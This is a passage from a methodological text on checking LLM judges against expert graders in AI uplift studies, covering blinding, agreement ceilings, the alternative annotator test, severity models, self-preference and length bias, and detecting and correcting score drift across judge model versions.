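Comparing a model judge's scores with experts' scores can easily mislead, because a poor judge can agree closely with experts if the sample is unsuitable or if the evaluators have already used the same answers to improve the rubric. Most of the work of checking a judge therefore goes into setting up the comparison.

### Choosing the answers and hiding their origin

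In an uplift study, the sample needs answers from both the people who worked with AI and those who worked without it. A judge may score plain answers accurately but be too generous to polished ones written with AI, and a sample from only one group can't reveal this. For *BenGER*, a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) picked three solutions to each of 15 exam-style cases: one by a person working unaided, one by a person working with AI and one by a model alone.

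The sample also needs answers from every score level. AISI's check of feasible answers, for example, couldn't reveal answers that had been wrongly failed. Drawing a set number of answers at random from each level in each group prevents this problem.

The experts shouldn't know whether an answer came from the AI-assisted group or the unassisted group. Evaluators can delete labels and remarks such as "the chatbot suggested", but they can't remove the style of machine-written prose without rewriting the answer. After scoring, they can ask the experts to guess each answer's group. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the blinding may have failed, although experts may also guess correctly because the assisted answers are better.

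Experts also shouldn't see the judge's scores or one another's. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose this rule in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* for testing judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students, though they have not yet run the expert stage. At least two experts should score each answer. They can discuss their differences later, but the evaluators should keep the original scores, because a consensus score doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. The person who wrote the task is a poor choice of scorer. Nagl and colleagues collected the task authors' marks separately and excluded them when measuring agreement among reviewers, because the authors knew which solution they had intended.

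### Comparing scores and sorting the errors

Evaluators should compare the judge with each expert as well as with the experts' average. Suppose 60% of the variation in one expert's scores comes from real differences between answers and the rest comes from error. Two such experts' scores will correlate at about 0.60. A judge that is as good as one of them, with independent errors, will also correlate at about 0.60 with each expert. But it will correlate at about 0.70 with the average of three experts, because averaging removes some of their errors. Comparing the 0.70 with the 0.60 would wrongly suggest that the judge is better than an expert.

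The next step is to read the answers on which the judge and the experts disagree and sort the errors by type, because different errors need different remedies. The table uses the earlier plan for measuring dye in a drink.

| Type of error | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for something absent | The judge passes "repeated readings" although the plan includes only one of each | Require a quotation |
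| A different threshold | The judge accepts a dilution that the plan never corrects for | State the threshold in the rubric |
| Rejection of a valid alternative | The judge fails a plan that adds known amounts of dye to the drink itself | Add the alternative to the rubric |
| Response to style | The judge raises the score when someone rewords the plan without changing its content | Change the judge or its instructions, then repeat the test |

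An overall agreement figure can also hide a criterion that the judge can't handle. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses one data set in which models rated photographs of skin lesions. The models were an acceptable substitute for a human rater on colour features, such as the number of colours present, but struggled with shape features, such as asymmetry.

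After revising the rubric, evaluators need to test it on answers they didn't use to revise it. Suppose they try ten versions of a rubric on the same 50 answers, and the judge's true rate of agreement with the experts is 80% under every version. If chance affects each version independently, the highest measured rate will be about 88%. On new answers, that version's rate would fall back to about 80%. If the evaluators use the new result to revise the rubric again, they need another set of new answers.

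### How disagreement among experts limits the check

If two experts each give the right yes-or-no verdict 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree with each other on 82% of answers. A perfect judge would agree with each of them on only 90%, so the experts' mistakes would be counted as the judge's. A judge that shared an expert's misconceptions would score higher than the perfect one.

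Graded scores have a similar ceiling. Even a perfect judge's expected correlation with the expert reference score is at most the square root of that score's reliability. If the experts' average has a reliability of 0.64, the ceiling is 0.80, so a judge that reaches 0.75 is close to the best possible result. The same 0.75 would be unimpressive if the experts hardly ever disagreed.

Human graders can disagree widely on law exams. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment by Hufeld (2024) in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' exams on the German scale from 0 to 18. On average, the highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 6.47 points apart.

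In one study, three reviewers marked each of 45 solutions without knowing its source. A model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored the same solutions with the same 100-point rubric. Its average score was only 0.01 points lower than the reviewers' average, but on a typical solution it was 10.8 points away from the mean of the three reviewers, sometimes above and sometimes below. The reviewers' highest and lowest scores for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average.

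If reviewers' errors are independent and roughly normal, a spread of 23.9 points among three people implies that a single reviewer's scores have a standard deviation of about 14 points around the score a very large panel would give. A perfect judge, which always gave the large panel's score, would still be about 6.5 points from the mean of three reviewers, and a fourth reviewer would be about 13 points from it. By this rough calculation, the model judge, at 10.8 points, was closer to the three reviewers' mean than another reviewer would have been, but clearly not perfect.

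The study also resembles an uplift study, because participants received tasks at random with or without permission to use AI. The advantage of AI assistance was 15.7 points in the judge's scores for all 220 human solutions, and about 14 points in the reviewers' scores for the solutions they marked. The reviewers marked only 15 human solutions from each condition, so their figure could easily be ten points too high or too low, and the close match is weak evidence that the judge measured the advantage correctly.

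### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed their test to check whether the judge could replace one of the experts. It needs at least three experts and leaves each one out in turn. For every answer, it compares how closely the judge and the omitted expert agree with the remaining experts.

For example, experts A, B and C might give a plan 4, 6 and 7 out of 10, while the judge gives it 6. The distance from the remaining experts is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between scores.

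| Expert left out | Judge's distance from the other two | Omitted expert's distance from the other two | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (4) | 0.71 | 2.55 | Judge |
| B (6) | 1.58 | 1.58 | Tie |
| C (7) | 1.41 | 2.24 | Judge |

Over all the answers, the test calculates two shares for each expert. One is the share of answers on which the judge is at least as close as the expert, and the other is the share on which the expert is at least as close as the judge. Ties count toward both. The judge "wins" against that expert if a significance test supports this inequality:

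judge's share > expert's share − ε

The allowance ε reflects the higher cost of experts compared with a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge passes if, after a correction for testing several people, it wins against at least half of those people.

The allowance makes the test easiest to pass on tasks where expertise matters most. With ε at 0.2 and a large enough sample, a judge can pass even if its share is 60% and the expert's is 75%. An evaluator of hazardous capabilities may reasonably choose a smaller allowance.

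Small samples make the test harder to pass. Suppose a judge and an expert tie on 30% of answers and each is closer on half the rest. With ε at 0.2, the expected difference is about 2.4 standard errors with 100 answers, which is enough to pass against three such experts. With 50 answers it is about 1.7, which is barely significant against one expert and not significant after correcting for three. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 answers.

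DeShong and colleagues use the opposite rule when they compare candidate judges with established ones. They keep a candidate if its agreement with the established judges is "not distinguishable" from those judges' agreement with each other, and they propose the same rule for the later comparison with experts. They point out that passing this check isn't evidence of equivalence. A smaller sample makes differences harder to detect and the check easier to pass.

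In the German study, two of six judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7, passed the test on human-written solutions, each winning against three of the five reviewers. But each reviewer had marked only 7 to 21 of the solutions compared, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini's share of wins was 15% to 95%. Nagl and colleagues call this a promising direction rather than an established result.

On model-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini won against none of the five reviewers, and the other judges also did worse than on human work. There were only 15 of these solutions, which by itself makes a pass less likely, but GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with the reviewers was also lower, at 0.64 compared with 0.76 for human work. This is a reason for an uplift study to check the judge separately on answers that contain a lot of machine-written text.

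Experts often divide the marking, so different people score different answers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to that situation. This version repeatedly draws a random sample of answers and three human scores for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's score. The judge passes if the replacement doesn't increase disagreement among the scores by more than a set margin (10% by default).

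Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first, judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and data set. With each judge's best prompt, they passed in 95. Success depended mainly on the task. About 100 answers were often enough. The researchers advise against using the test when human agreement, corrected for chance, is below 0.2, because the experts' scores then have too little in common for a judge to match.

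Neither version can show that the experts are right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, by their measure, the ideal judge on graded scores always returns the experts' average. If all the experts overlook a flaw that would ruin a plan, a judge that penalizes the flaw will do worse on the test than one that doesn't.

### Separating a harsh judge from a weak answer

A low score can mean that the answer is poor or that the grader is severe. The UK AI Security Institute's method for telling these apart is a Bayesian regression, which estimates several influences on a score at once and gives a range of plausible values for each. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, explain it with an invented researcher, Florence, who wants to know which of two language models answers questions better and whether her model judge marks as she does. The core of the regression is:

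φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × system

Here *grader* is +1 for the judge and −1 for Florence, and *system* is +1 for model A and −1 for model B. The result, φ, is a position on a continuous hidden scale of quality. The regression also estimates cutpoints that divide this scale into the rubric's ten scores, so it doesn't assume that the step from 5 to 6 is the same size as the step from 9 to 10.

Suppose β₀ is 0, β₁ is −0.5 and β₂ is 0.8. The four positions are then:

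| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 1.3 | −0.3 | 1.6 |
| Judge | 0.3 | −1.3 | 1.6 |

The judge is one unit harsher than Florence on both models, so the difference between the models is the same for both graders. These units aren't rubric points, so an evaluator has to predict scores with the fitted regression to express the harshness in points.

In one of their examples, Dubois and colleagues found clear evidence that the judge scored lower than Florence and that model A was better than model B. In another, an ordinary measure of agreement between graders was below zero, but agreement rose substantially when the researchers removed each grader's estimated severity. The graders had mostly been consistent in applying different standards, which clearer instructions or an adjustment to the scores might fix.

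All of these examples use simulated data. They show how the method separates patterns that the researchers built into the data, but they are not evidence of how severe real judges are. The method also can't determine whether the judge or the human graders are right. With one human grader, β₁ is half the difference between the judge and that person, who may be unusually lenient.

### Judges that favour their own writing, or long answers

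The simple equation assumes that the judge is equally harsh to both systems, which may not be true. Earlier studies that Dubois and colleagues cite found that model judges tend to show self-preference, giving higher scores to their own text and to machine-written text over human text. DeShong and colleagues cite later work that links self-preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, so using a judge from a different company may not remove it. Judges can also show length bias, preferring longer answers whatever their quality.

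A model judge's bias toward model-written prose or longer answers could exaggerate the benefit of AI in an uplift study. People with AI access may paste in a model's prose, and they tend to write longer answers, as in OpenAI's 2024 study.

Dubois and colleagues test for self-preference by adding a separate term for each combination of grader and system. An uplift researcher could replace system with study group, and the added terms would then show whether the judge favours the group with AI access more than the experts do. The effect of length also needs to be compared with experts, since a longer answer may deserve a higher score. Giving each grader a separate coefficient for length shows whether extra words raise the judge's scores more than the experts' on the same answers.

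DeShong and colleagues tested for self-preference without human scores. Five judges marked answers from two small models, and they checked whether a judge from the same family as one of the models favoured it more than a control judge did. No judge met their criterion for bias. But this design can't detect a preference that all the judges share, such as one for machine-written prose in general.

The same problem limits a result from the German study. When Nagl and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4-mini as the judge with each of the other five models, the ranking of 12 AI systems hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. This is evidence against a strong preference for one company's models, but it can't rule out a preference for models over people, because every system in the ranking was a model.

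### Why more runs or more judges may not help

Repeated runs, such as AISI's ten per answer, reduce random error but not an error that the judge makes every time. If *b* is the constant error and *s* is the standard deviation of the random error, the typical error of an average over *k* runs is:

typical error = √(b² + s² ÷ k)

Suppose a judge's bias and the random error in a single run are both 1 point on a ten-point scale. The typical error of the average score is then 1.41 points with one run, 1.05 with ten and 1.005 with a hundred. After ten runs, nearly all the remaining error is bias, so more runs make the score look more precise without making it noticeably more accurate.

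A panel of different judges can do better, because one judge's constant error may cancel another's. How much better depends on *r*, the average correlation between the judges' errors. If the judges are equally accurate, a panel of *k* judges is worth this many independent ones:

effective number of judges = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are only as informative as about 1.5 independent judges, and even an unlimited number would be only as informative as about 1.7. Real judges' errors can overlap heavily, as Rao and Callison-Burch found for one judge's most confident mistakes.

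Results for panels of model judges are mixed. DeShong and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of small models from different families agreed with human raters more than one large model did. Calderon and colleagues, using models from 2024, found that combining the verdicts of several models and prompts was no better than showing a single model four marked examples.

A second judge still helps estimate how much a result depends on the choice of judge. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on simulated physics experiments. GPT-5.2 scored all 1,850 attempts from 0 to 4, and GPT-5.4 then rescored 207 of them, chosen to cover every agent, type of task and score level.

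| GPT-5.4's score compared with GPT-5.2's | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Two points higher | 1 |
| One point higher | 37 |
| The same | 163 |
| One point lower | 6 |

The two judges gave the same score 79% of the time, and GPT-5.4 was 0.16 points more lenient on average. It was the more lenient judge in 38 of the 44 disagreements. Random error would have split them about evenly, so most of the disagreement probably reflects a difference in severity.

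The audit could not detect mistakes that both judges made. Both are OpenAI models, and both read the same review of the agent's code, which another model call had written. If that review missed an error, both judges could miss it too. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a broad comparison with human graders to future work.

### How many answers do the experts need to mark?

If a judge and an expert give the same pass-or-fail verdict on 45 of 50 answers, they agree on 90%, with a 95% interval (by Wilson's method) of about 79% to 96%. Across many similar answers, the judge might therefore disagree with the expert on as few as one in 25 or as many as one in five.

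If only five of the 50 answers truly pass, three very different judges could all reach that 90%. The brackets in the table give 95% intervals.

| Judge | True passes found (sensitivity) | True failures found (specificity) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails every answer | 0 of 5 (0% to 43%) | 45 of 45 (92% to 100%) | 45 of 50 |
| Makes both kinds of error | 3 of 5 (23% to 88%) | 42 of 45 (82% to 98%) | 45 of 50 |
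| Is too lenient | 5 of 5 (57% to 100%) | 40 of 45 (77% to 95%) | 45 of 50 |

Even the judge that finds all five good answers might miss four in ten in the long run. Estimating a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 answers that truly pass. At a pass rate of 10%, experts would have to mark about 600 randomly chosen answers to find that many. The 50 to 100 answers recommended for the alternative annotator test are therefore too few to measure sensitivity this precisely when success is rare.

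Evaluators can have experts mark fewer answers by sampling more heavily from those the judge passed, where true passes are more common, but then they have to weight the results. Suppose the judge passes 60 answers out of 500 and fails 440. Experts mark 50 from each set and find that 40 of the judge's passes and two of its failures should pass. In the sample, the judge passed 40 of the 42 answers that should pass, or 95%. But each failure in the sample represents 8.8 failures in the study, while each pass represents only 1.2 passes. After weighting, about 48 of the answers the judge passed and about 18 of those it failed should pass, so its sensitivity is about 73%.

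Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the sample of 50 failures, of which two (4%) were good answers. The 95% interval for that 4% runs from about 1% to 13%, so the judge may have missed between five and 59 good answers in the study. Its sensitivity could therefore be from about 45% to 91%, even before allowing for uncertainty about its passes. To narrow that range, the experts would need to mark many more of the answers that the judge failed.

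## Why do a judge's scores drift, and how is drift caught?

If an evaluator repeats an uplift study a year later and the AI group scores higher, the evaluator can't tell from the totals alone whether the AI has become more helpful or the judge has drifted toward more generous scoring.

A judge's scores vary at random between runs, so one changed score isn't evidence of drift. Random variation largely cancels over many answers, whereas drift shifts the average score or changes the order of the answers by more than chance can explain. An evaluator can detect drift by scoring a set of answers twice with the old version of the judge, to measure the random variation, and then scoring the same set with the new version.

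### Four things that can change

The model behind the judge may change. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) counts five versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus released between February and September 2026. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) notes that providers may also update or retire a model without notice, which can make an earlier check of a judge impossible to repeat.

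Changing the prompt or rubric can matter as much, even if the model stays the same. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) told a judge to keep the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt. The judge's average scores for summaries fell by 10 to 23% of the scale, depending on which quality it was rating.

Human graders' standards also change as they read. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people needed criteria to grade model outputs but could not say what their criteria were until they had graded some. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. The paper calls this "criteria drift". In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators' scores shifted and diverged over three rounds of grading, and evaluators tended to treat dense answers with many references as good.

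Some of these changes may improve a rubric. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that experts became more likely to add criteria about formatting and readability after they saw outputs, and asked whether their standards had changed or they were reacting to those particular outputs. In an uplift study, experts who add a readability criterion after reading polished answers from the AI group could bias the rubric in that group's favor.

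An evaluator who adjusts a judge to match experts' scores copies the standard the experts held at the time, and that standard can drift. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, with one control idea in both. To correct for drift, the researchers took the change in each person's rating of the control idea and subtracted it from that person's second-wave ratings of AI-generated ideas. A single idea gives a noisy estimate of drift, so an uplift study would do better to have its experts mark several answers again.

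Finally, the answers may change while the judge stays the same. This distorts comparisons over time in a similar way to drift, though it isn't strictly drift, because any given answer would still get its old score. Dietz and colleagues warn that researchers usually check judges on systems that existed when they built the test, so a judge may fail to recognise good work from later systems. The 48 biology answers in RAND's comparison, for instance, all came from one small, old model. Experts have to mark a sample of new answers to catch this problem, because rescoring old ones can't reveal it.

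### How far a new version can move the scores

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) reports an audit of essay marking by 12 model judges from four providers. All 12 scored 977 Portuguese essays on the 0-to-1,000 scale of Brazil's national secondary-school examination, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Each judge scored each of its essays three times.

On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3, scored 30 points above the human reference on average, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 189 points below it, a gap of 219 points. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so an evaluator who compared the judges by correlation would have missed the difference in severity. On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges was 15 to 33% of the score range, while two trained human raters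 differed by about 1%.

The audit included five pairs of older and newer models. In the table, a positive shift means the newer model was more lenient. The last column gives 90% intervals for the change in agreement with human scores, measured by a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses.

| Version change | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
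| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and the two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions. For the 11 judges that Sunkavalli tested at two temperatures, average scores differed by at most 9 points between the two.

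Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions of the judge would have revealed most of these shifts. In simulations, Sunkavalli tested whether the average difference between the two versions' scores was zero. The test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time each, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. Detecting the 19-point Opus shift took about 100 essays.

The number of answers needed depends on the size of the shift and on how much the difference between versions varies from answer to answer. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% significance level, a rough formula is:

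n ≈ 8 × (s ÷ d)² + 2

Here d is the shift, and s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions' scores for the same answer. If s is 1 point on a ten-point scale, the check needs about 10 answers to detect a one-point shift, 34 for half a point and 200 for a fifth of a point.

Two of the audit's predictions failed. Sunkavalli expected "silent drift", in which a judge's severity changes but its agreement with people stays the same. In four of the five pairs, agreement changed too, so an evaluator who tracked only agreement would have had some warning, but no direct sign of whether the judge had become harsher or more lenient. Sunkavalli also expected that correcting for severity would change the judges' ranking by agreement, but none of the changes in rank was larger than chance could produce. The test could have missed small reversals.

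The shifts appeared in essay scoring and could be larger or smaller on hazardous tasks, such as a plan for laboratory work. The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from websites that mark practice essays, so they are a rough reference. The judges returned scores without reasoning, so the results may not apply to judges that reason first.

In November 2026, Guo reported still larger changes in peer review. Models read papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and rated them from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 favour acceptance. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 3 or 4 to 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers, and Opus 5.5 gave a 3 or 4 to 10% of the same papers. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper's rating rose from 1 or 2 to 3 or 4 in either comparison. Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in about 24% of all initial reviews for the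 conference, so by that standard Opus 4.6 was far too lenient and Opus 5.5 was too harsh.

Random variation can't explain changes this large. When Guo ran the same models again on a smaller sample of up to 24 papers, between one and five papers crossed the line. Changing the version moved 15 of 22 papers across it for Opus and 17 of 24 for Gemini. Telling the models that the conference accepts about 30% of papers didn't help, since the two Opus versions still differed by 79 percentage points on that sample.

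The order of the papers changed much less. Guo also asked the models to place each paper in a percentile among all submissions. On a set of 57 papers, the two Opus versions' percentiles correlated at 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. The rating scale made the difference look larger. It has four levels, but 20 models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, so it was binary in practice, and a moderate change in severity was enough to reverse many verdicts.

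### The same drift in graded and binary scores

Suppose ten unassisted participants score 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the pass mark is 5. Their mean is 5.8, and 80% pass. If a new version of the judge is one point harsher, the mean falls to 4.8, while the pass rate falls to 50% because the three participants who had scored exactly 5 now fail.

Now suppose ten participants with AI each score one point higher than their unassisted counterparts, and the judge is equally harsh to both groups.

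| | Old version | One point harsher |
|---|---|---|
| Mean without AI | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Mean with AI | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Difference in means | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pass rate without AI | 80% | 50% |
| Pass rate with AI | 90% | 80% |
| Difference in pass rates | 10 points | 30 points |

The difference in means stays the same, while the difference in pass rates triples. Someone who saw only the pass rates might conclude that AI assistance had become much more useful, although nobody's answer had changed.

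Pass-or-fail scores can also hide drift. If every participant had scored either 1 to 3 or 7 to 10, a one-point shift in either direction would change the mean score but not any verdict.

A checklist can show where a judge's scores have drifted. If a judge stops accepting a generic chloroplast vector in AISI's petunia task, the pass rate for that criterion falls and the others stay the same. On AISI's cumulative end-to-end scale, the same change could lower a plan's score from 8 to 2, and the final score alone wouldn't show whether the judge had changed how it scored one requirement or several.

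### Changes that an average can miss

In October 2026, Zhang and Yang (*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*) tested three pairs of open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' files, so the researchers knew exactly which version they were running. The models scored proposals for machine-learning research after human reviewers had rated the proposals' soundness and identified their flaws. Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of failure.

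| Failure | What happens | Main example | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Scores move up or down together | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Adjust the scores |
| Order | Answers change places | Gemma 3 to 4 | Rescore the answers or keep the old judge |
| Resolution | The judge stops telling answers apart | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Don't use the new judge |

Qwen became more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma became harsher by only 0.11 standard deviations on average, and the interval included zero. But the new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations harsher on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. An evaluator who checked only the average might have missed these changes.

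The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score. This problem is easy to see on a graded scale, but a yes-or-no judge that fails 93% of answers to a very hard task may look normal. Evaluators would need to give the judge some answers that experts have passed to check whether it can still recognise a passing answer.

The three types can overlap. Qwen's ranking of the proposals also changed more between versions than between two runs of the same version. Even a linear adjustment that Zhang and Yang fitted to a large pool of 220 proposals removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores had changed. Adjusting Qwen's scores could therefore correct the average but not the scores of particular proposals.

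The effect of a prompt also depends on the model version. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning restored some of the spread in the new Mistral's scores but had little effect on the old Mistral's. When Zhang and Yang attached a list of flaws from another proposal, the old Qwen lowered its scores for sound proposals by 0.95 points and the new Qwen by 0.30. Evaluators therefore need to retest a prompt when they move to a new version of the model.

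Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judge calls before anyone uses a new version of a judge. It tests first for lost resolution, then for a changed order and finally for a shifted origin. Because they settled the thresholds after seeing most of their data, their three examples can't validate them. They later applied the same thresholds to the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and the check correctly showed that an adjustment was needed, but it understated how often the versions disagreed. The two versions put 12.5% of the 48 proposals in the check on opposite sides of the cutoff, compared with 33% of the larger pool.

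### What explanations add

Written reasons can help explain a change in scores, but they are a poor way to detect one. The new Mistral gave nearly every proposal the same score but still wrote reasons specific to each, so a person who read the reasons without looking at the distribution of scores would have seen nothing wrong. When Zhang and Yang asked the new version only to list flaws, its lists separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than the old version's did.

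Guo tested how much of the change in peer review came from the written critiques. He removed all scores and recommendations from the critiques by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 and had each model rate both sets without seeing the papers. The acceptance rate on these 79 papers fell by 51 percentage points in total, a change that splits into three parts.

| Part of the change | Effect on acceptance rate |
|---|---|
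| The newer version writes the critique | −35 points |
| The newer version rates the same critique | +14 points |
| The full review's rating departs further from the rating of its critique alone | −30 points |
| Total | −51 points |

After another model rewrote the critiques in neutral language, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. For 30 of the papers, a model checked the weaknesses against the text and found support for 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's. So Opus 5.5 found more faults, and most were real by that check, but no person confirmed this.

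The 30-point part is harder to detect by reading. It comes from ratings in the full reviews that the critiques alone don't explain. In a smaller test on 22 papers, the corresponding part shrank from 39 points to 18 when the models were given the paper as well as the critique, so some of it probably reflects features of the papers that affected the ratings but were left out of the critiques.

It makes sense for an uplift study to keep the judge's reasons along with its scores. If the scores on a fixed set of answers fall, an evaluator can compare the faults cited by the old and new versions of the judge to see whether it now notices an extra problem or treats a familiar one more severely. The evaluator still needs the scores to measure how much the result has changed.

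### Did the judge change, or did the answers?

When a company uses a judge to monitor an AI product continuously, a fall in scores could mean a worse product or a harsher judge. In June 2026, Li published a method for distinguishing the two. The company sets aside an anchor set, a fixed set of answers that people have already scored, and the current judge rescores an anchor answer at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect these answers, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed.

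Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate can raise one each time it is run. In Li's simulations, a common test run after every new anchor score raised a false alarm in 75% of the sequences in which nothing had changed.

Li instead keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. After each anchor score, the method multiplies it by:

1 + λ × (g₀ − g)

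Here g is the gap between the judge's score and the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and g₀ is the average gap at the start. The method sets λ, which works like the stake in a bet, before the new score arrives. If the judge hasn't changed, the factor averages 1, and the chance that the running product will ever reach 100 is at most 1%. If the judge becomes harsher, g tends to fall below g₀ and the product grows. A second product with the sign reversed detects leniency. Five qualities with two directions each make ten products, so raising an alarm when any product reaches 100 keeps the total chance of a false alarm to at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

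A separate alarm monitors the product's own scores. If both alarms go off, the method attributes the change to the judge when the anchor alarm went off first or within a set waiting period after the product alarm. With 200 anchor answers, a rescoring after every fifth item and a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly identified the stricter prompt as the cause in 110 of 120 simulated runs on chatbot replies and in every run on summaries. It also detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on chatbot replies and 50 of 60 on summaries.

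The method can mislead when there are too few anchors. With 50 anchor answers and a rescoring after every twentieth item, it wrongly attributed a large simulated change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot replies, because the product alarm went off long before the anchor alarm. When the judge and the product change at the same time, the method attributes the change only to the judge. The company then has to correct or replace the judge before it can tell whether the product got worse.

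Most uplift studies are too short to use the method as it stands. The switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash typically took about 500 items to detect, and a study with 100 participants and five questions would be over by then. A simpler approach for a study of that size is to score the whole anchor set before and after grading and compare the two sets of scores once. An institute that tests new models every few months could use the continuous version.

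### Keeping old and new scores comparable

The simplest precaution is to use the same judge throughout. Evaluators can request a dated version of the model and record it with the prompt, temperature and reasoning setting, but they can't make a provider keep offering it. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it scored the English ones. An open-weight judge avoids that risk, though a judge that never changes may become less suitable as the answers change.

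Evaluators who keep the original answers can rescore them all with the new judge, so that every score comes from the same judge. The essay audit made more than 110,000 judge calls for about $460, so rescoring is usually cheap, although longer answers and explained scores would cost more. Zhang and Yang also recommend rescoring when a new version ranks the answers in a different order. Rescoring can change published results, and the new judge must itself be checked against experts.

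An anchor set can show whether rescoring is necessary. The judge's old scores on the anchors are enough to detect a change, but only expert scores can show whether the judge got better or worse. The anchors should come from the same kind of task as the study. The new Mistral's scores collapsed on research proposals but not on code reviews, so code reviews would not have revealed the problem. The anchors should also cover the whole range of scores, with plenty near the pass mark. The old Gemma gave all its anchor proposals scores between 6 and 8, and the adjustment that Zhang and Yang fitted to those scores failed badly on other proposals.

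The human scores on anchor items can also become outdated. If experts come to understand a task differently, or a rubric takes on a new meaning, a judge can depart from the old scores because it applies the new standard correctly. Li recommends having people rescore the anchors periodically.

Equating converts scores from one version of a judge to the scale of another. The simplest form adds the average difference on the anchors. If the new version scores them one point lower, for instance, the evaluator adds one point to all its scores. Linear equating also corrects for a difference in spread:

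adjusted score = old mean + (old SD ÷ new SD) × (new score − new mean)

The means and standard deviations come from the anchor set. In a simulation of the change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to convert each version's scores to the human scale. On average, this removed the false 133-point decline, and in 95% of simulated cases the remaining error was within 13 points.

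Equating works much better for averages than for individual answers. Nova Lite, a harsh judge, wrongly failed 56% of all the Portuguese essays at a pass mark of 600. After an adjustment based on 100 human-scored essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its verdicts were still wrong. With the same number of human-scored essays, the more elaborate method of matching the whole distribution of scores gave larger errors than adding the average difference between human and judge scores, apparently because it fitted those essays too closely.

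The method also needs graded scores. If the evaluators recorded only pass or fail, they can't add a point to a failed answer to see whether it would have passed. They can estimate how the overall pass rate changed, but they would have to rescore the answers to find out which verdicts changed.

Guo tested another remedy, setting a separate cutoff for each version so that each passed the 30% of papers it rated highest. The two Opus versions then agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when they used their raw ratings. This method suits a conference with a fixed number of places, but an institute couldn't use it to track dangerous capabilities over time, because 30% of answers would pass every year, however good they became.

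Within a single uplift study, the best protection against drift is to grade both groups' answers together, in random order, with the same version of the judge. If a judge scores the unassisted answers in March and the AI-assisted ones in June, and has become one point more lenient by then, the study will overstate uplift by one point. If the answers are mixed, an unannounced update halfway through affects both groups about equally. The same precaution works for human graders, whose standards may change during a week of marking.

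Mixing the two groups' answers doesn't make this year's scores comparable with last year's. That still requires anchors or rescoring. Mixing also doesn't help if the judge treats the groups' answers differently. The difference in pass rates can still change if the judge becomes stricter or more lenient, so evaluators should report the difference in average scores as well.

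## How do grading errors distort the measured effect of AI assistance?

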